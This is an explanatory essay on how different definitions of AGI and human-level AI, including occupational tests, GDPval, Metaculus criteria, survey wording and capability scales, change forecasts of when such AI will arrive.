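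Exams also leave out much of what a job involves. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that tests designed to compare people can mislead when a machine takes them. An examiner who watches a trucker reverse into a bay doesn't check whether the trucker can notice a load slipping or call the depot about a wrong address, because almost any adult who can drive a truck can do those things. We can't assume that a machine that passes the same test can do them, just as we can't assume that a machine that earns a university degree has a graduate's other abilities.

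### Tasks, projects and jobs

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is the closest test so far to Muehlhauser's scheme for office work. It uses samples of actual work instead of exams, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as self-contained tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors. Graders compare the model's work with an experienced professional's. A model that wins or ties 50% of the comparisons is roughly at parity with the professionals.

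TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5 38.8% in the first results. In later results, several models scored above 50%, and the best reached about 74%.

The newest rankings now compare models with each other instead of with people, so they don't show how often a model would beat a professional. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Claude Opus 5.5 led in autumn 2026 with 1,866, while the model used to set the scale had 1,600. The usual Elo formula predicts that Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model.

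Even a perfect GDPval score would not mean that AI had automated the 44 occupations it covers. They include registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors, whose work only partly consists of producing documents on a computer. GDPval also gives the AI a defined task and the necessary files, but in many office jobs, deciding what the task is and gathering the files is a large part of the work.

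The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, which were larger than GDPval's tasks. In its first results, the best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects, a month after Claude had nearly matched experts on GDPval. Length does not explain the whole difference, because many of the projects called for video, 3D models or architectural drawings, which the models of the time handled poorly. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 2.5% figure does not show what AI can do now. It does show that two measures of "doing the work" can give very different results at almost the same time.

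Programming is probably the job on Nilsson's list where AI has gone furthest. But Decrypt reported in October 2026 that at Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Muehlhauser's version of the test requires complete automation. Although a system that writes nearly all the code makes programmers far more productive, it has not automated their job if it still needs them to direct it.

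### Who chooses the list?

A machine's score on the employment test depends on whether the examiner counts occupations or workers. If a town employs two programmers, two paralegals, one proofreader, 30 housekeepers and 15 security guards, a machine that can completely do only the first three jobs would score 60% by occupation but 10% by number of workers.

| What the examiner counts | Automated | Score |
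| --- | --- | --- |
| Only occupations done at a computer | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| All occupations equally | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Every worker equally | 5 of 50 | 10% |

With a pass mark of 50%, the machine passes on the first two counts and fails on the third. With a pass mark of 95%, the share of occupations Muehlhauser chose in his 2016 standard, it passes only if the examiner leaves out the housekeepers and guards. Leaving them out would be inconsistent with Nilsson's sample, because about half the jobs in it are physical.

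## How much does the choice of definition change a forecast?

Changing the definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two similar descriptions of machines that outperform human workers were 69 years apart. On the forecasting site Metaculus, however, the medians for two definitions of general AI were less than five years apart in June 2026. Muehlhauser thought an imprecise term was good enough to work with, and he was probably right about research, but a forecast needs a more precise definition because someone eventually has to decide whether it came true.

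### Counting before set theory

In his June 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser argued for tolerating vague terms. He quoted the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that nobody can start with anything precise and that precision has to come along the way. The physicist Milan Ćirković supplied the example of number, which mathematicians properly defined only in the twentieth century, after they had developed axiomatic set theory and long after people had begun doing arithmetic. Mathematicians also used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years before they understood what it meant, because it shortened their work and gave correct results.

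Muehlhauser used the self-driving car as an example from engineering. People have given the term various vague meanings since the 1930s, and he listed machines that might or might not qualify. A modified 1955 Studebaker could brake for obstacles, but somebody had to program each turn beforehand. In 1995 the Navlab car crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. By 2013 Google's car had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but it still struggled with snow and difficult merges. Engineers could measure improvements in accident rates, speed and how often a car got stuck without settling which of these was the first self-driving car.

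Muehlhauser set one limit on definitions, that a term is useless if it carries no information. Two statements about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 came close to using "AGI" that way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Readers could not learn from either statement what Astra can do or what finding would prove the statement wrong.

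### What the three sceptics were asked

Hayes, Uther and Bundy had declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive, but they did not object to research on it. Muehlhauser answered them with examples of people making progress on a problem, which is different from predicting when someone will solve it.

Muehlhauser's own car example shows how the definition can change whether a forecast comes true. Suppose that in 1985 someone had forecast a self-driving car within ten years. If driving 98.2% of the way across a continent is enough, Navlab fulfilled the forecast on time. If the car must also cope with snow, the forecast was still unfulfilled in 2013. The engineers could keep improving the car without settling on a definition, but anyone who had bet on the forecast would need one to settle the bet. So the sceptics were right that "when will human-level AI arrive?" has no single answer until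 someone says what would count. If they also thought that nobody could say, they were mistaken, since anyone can stipulate a test, as Muehlhauser did two months later.

Muehlhauser had tried to forecast AI in May 2013, in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* Informed people's estimates ran from a few decades to a thousand years. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he distrusted expert surveys because they were probably more likely to include optimists, and because experts are bad at this sort of prediction. Extrapolating from hardware would not work either, since AI also needs software, whose progress is less smooth and harder to measure. He concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years (arriving before 2043) or more than 100 (arriving after 2113).

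All those reasons for doubt concern the evidence. A survey ten years later showed that wording could produce just as wide a spread.

### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, in the third wave of a series that began in 2016. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

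| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat workers at every task could also do every occupation. By these definitions, full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents put it 69 years later.

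The order of the questions may explain part of this. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had estimated when machines would take over particular jobs, such as truck driving and surgery, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than somebody thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Respondents may also have thought that a job involves more than its separate tasks. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports a median of 2073 for the pooled answers to both questions, though it is not obvious what that date is a forecast of.

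The medians of 2047 and 2116 happen to lie near the two ends of Muehlhauser's range, so changing the wording moved the median across nearly the whole period that he thought the evidence left open. New evidence had a smaller effect. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while ChatGPT became famous, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years earlier, from 2059 to 2047.

The wording mattered much less for the early dates. The respondents' 10% dates are only ten years apart, so a government preparing for early arrival would not plan very differently under the two definitions. The dates are less useful now because the respondents gave them before most of the recent progress in AI.

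### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' forecasts, deals with vagueness by attaching resolution criteria to each question, which are written conditions for deciding when the forecast event has happened. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site, remarks in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that the term "AGI" has become even more important but no better defined.

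Two of the site's questions ask when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI and a "general" AI. Each question requires one unified system to meet four conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to unmask the machine |
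| Language or knowledge | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns | An average of 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | A score at the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
| Acting in an environment | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |
| Median, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
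| Median, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |

The Metaculus medians for June 2026 differ by four years and eight months, much less than the gap in the survey, probably because both questions consist of a few specific tests. Neither question requires a machine to do anybody's job, so "general AI" on Metaculus does not mean a replacement for human workers. Assembling the model Ferrari is the only physical task in either question.

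Forecasts have also changed a lot while the definition stayed the same. The median forecast for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median moved 16 years earlier in two years, more than three times the gap between the forecasts for the two questions in June 2026.

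### Why the "weakly general" question stays open

Metaculus published the weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Anthony meant all four conditions to be easy for a typical college-educated person. When it opened, the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded the Metaculus median as 18 October 2025. At the end of October 2025, the median was two years away. Eight months later it was still two years away, although AI had improved a great deal.

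Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four conditions as met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-3 had passed the pronoun test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, leaving only the video game. In the pronoun test, called the Winograd Schema Challenge, the machine must say what "it" refers to in sentences such as "the ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long".

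Mollick's count doesn't resolve the question. He named three different models, and the criteria require one system. That is the least serious obstacle, since a newer model can presumably do what its predecessors did. The other obstacles are in the details of the conditions:

- Metaculus's administrators read the Loebner silver standard as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to catch the machine out. GPT-4.5 fooled students and paid participants, who mostly made small talk.
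- For the SAT, the system may have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Developers rarely publish their training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten. A model could get every answer right and still fail the condition.
- The system must learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game is notoriously hard for machines that learn by trial and error, because a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points.

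The requirement of a unified system is meant to exclude something like the Kludge AI. For instance, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game.

Forecasters disagree about which condition is the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked the Turing test because it is the only condition with opponents trying to make the machine fail. One bettor on the market about 2025 pointed to the game and the unified system instead. The question was still open in June 2026, although a system might have been able to meet the conditions by then. The reason may only be that nobody had run the game under the right rules, or that no developer could show what was in its training data. When the question opened, the hard part was predicting the technology. To forecast the date well now,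 one has to predict whether anybody will organise the tests and how strictly the administrators will read their own criteria.

### Levels and percentages

A single pass mark also throws away information about systems that fall just short of it. Two groups of researchers have proposed scales instead.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, classified AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. The Google DeepMind team included Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence Muehlhauser had borrowed. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these levels is "emerging", where they put the general-purpose chatbots of 2023. They rated the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow.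 They graded autonomy separately because how much freedom people give a system is different from what it can do.

Such a scale lets a forecaster give a date for each level, and two people who disagree about "AGI" may agree about "competent". But the framework did not include a list of the tasks a general system must do, so someone would have to write one before anybody could score a forecast.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with a large group of colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten broad abilities to test, drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and memory. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

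GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and his colleagues add the ten scores together, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. If they used the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, that single zero would make GPT-5's overall score zero. Neither calculation is obviously correct. Adding suits someone who wants to track progress. Multiplying suits someone who thinks an office worker unable to remember last week would lose much more than a tenth of their usefulness.

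The equal weights are open to challenge too, since no experiment shows that processing speed matters exactly as much as reasoning. The theory also describes how abilities vary among people, so tests based on it may miss abilities that nearly everyone has but a machine might lack, such as forming long-term memories. The list also leaves out physical skill, so a system could score 100% without being able to make coffee.

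Even people who help to write a definition may not stick to it. Marcus co-wrote a definition of AGI with Hendrycks, but in the argument over Astra he turned to ten requirements from one of his bets. Forrester thinks some of these look more like superintelligence than AGI, and calls the switch moving the goalposts. Switching also makes a forecast of "AGI" impossible to score, because the definition changes as the forecast date approaches.

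### Is a language model a Kludge AI?

GPT-5's scores are as uneven as the Kludge AI's, but so are most people's. The Kludge AI fell short because it couldn't solve fairly arbitrary problems or transfer what it had learned.

In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of working. No person is perfect or has mastered every subject, so it would be odd to require either of a machine.

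The best evidence on their side came seven months later. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to explore each one, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, so a bundle of programs written for known tasks would have nothing to apply. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, according to AGI Society.

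The opposing case rests on how little models learn from practice. The research group Epoch AI had language models play part of the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times. The models had the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. It told them that only the last fifth of the games would count, so they had good reason to experiment early on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. People may also need dozens of games to master it, but they improve as they play.

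These results are compatible, since Epoch AI's models were older than Astra and the tasks differ. An ARC puzzle can be worked out within one session, while doing well at the card game depends on remembering what went wrong in earlier sessions. Memory also seems to matter a great deal, because Astra's two scores came from the same model and the main change was how much of its earlier reasoning it could keep.

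So the uneven scores alone don't make a language model a Kludge AI. Muehlhauser judged intelligence by performance alone, so it matters little that a language model is one network and not a bundle of programs. By that standard, Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles are good evidence that it has the problem-solving ability the Kludge AI lacked. The evidence that language models learn from experience and apply the lessons elsewhere is weaker, and an employer would be concerned about a person who learned nothing from 30 games.

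### Judging AI by its effects

Open Philanthropy, the funder that Muehlhauser joined after MIRI, mostly avoided the argument over general intelligence. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't mention generality, so a collection of narrow systems, even a Kludge AI, would qualify if it changed the world enough, while a highly capable general system that never left the laboratory would not.

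Muehlhauser used the term in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, his December 2020 account of the grants he oversaw. The term suits that work because a funder who wants society to be ready for an upheaval has little reason to care whether the machines that cause it pass a test of intelligence. He had reasoned similarly in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), where he wrote that he was mostly interested in "what machines can do, not how they do it".

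Effects are harder to date than abilities, though. Historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began, and people living through a comparable change might need decades to agree that it had happened. Forecasting transformative AI also requires predicting how quickly firms will adopt the machines and what governments will allow. In the 2015 study, Muehlhauser wanted a target he could put dates on, so he used a standard based on occupations, which an examiner could at least check one at a time.
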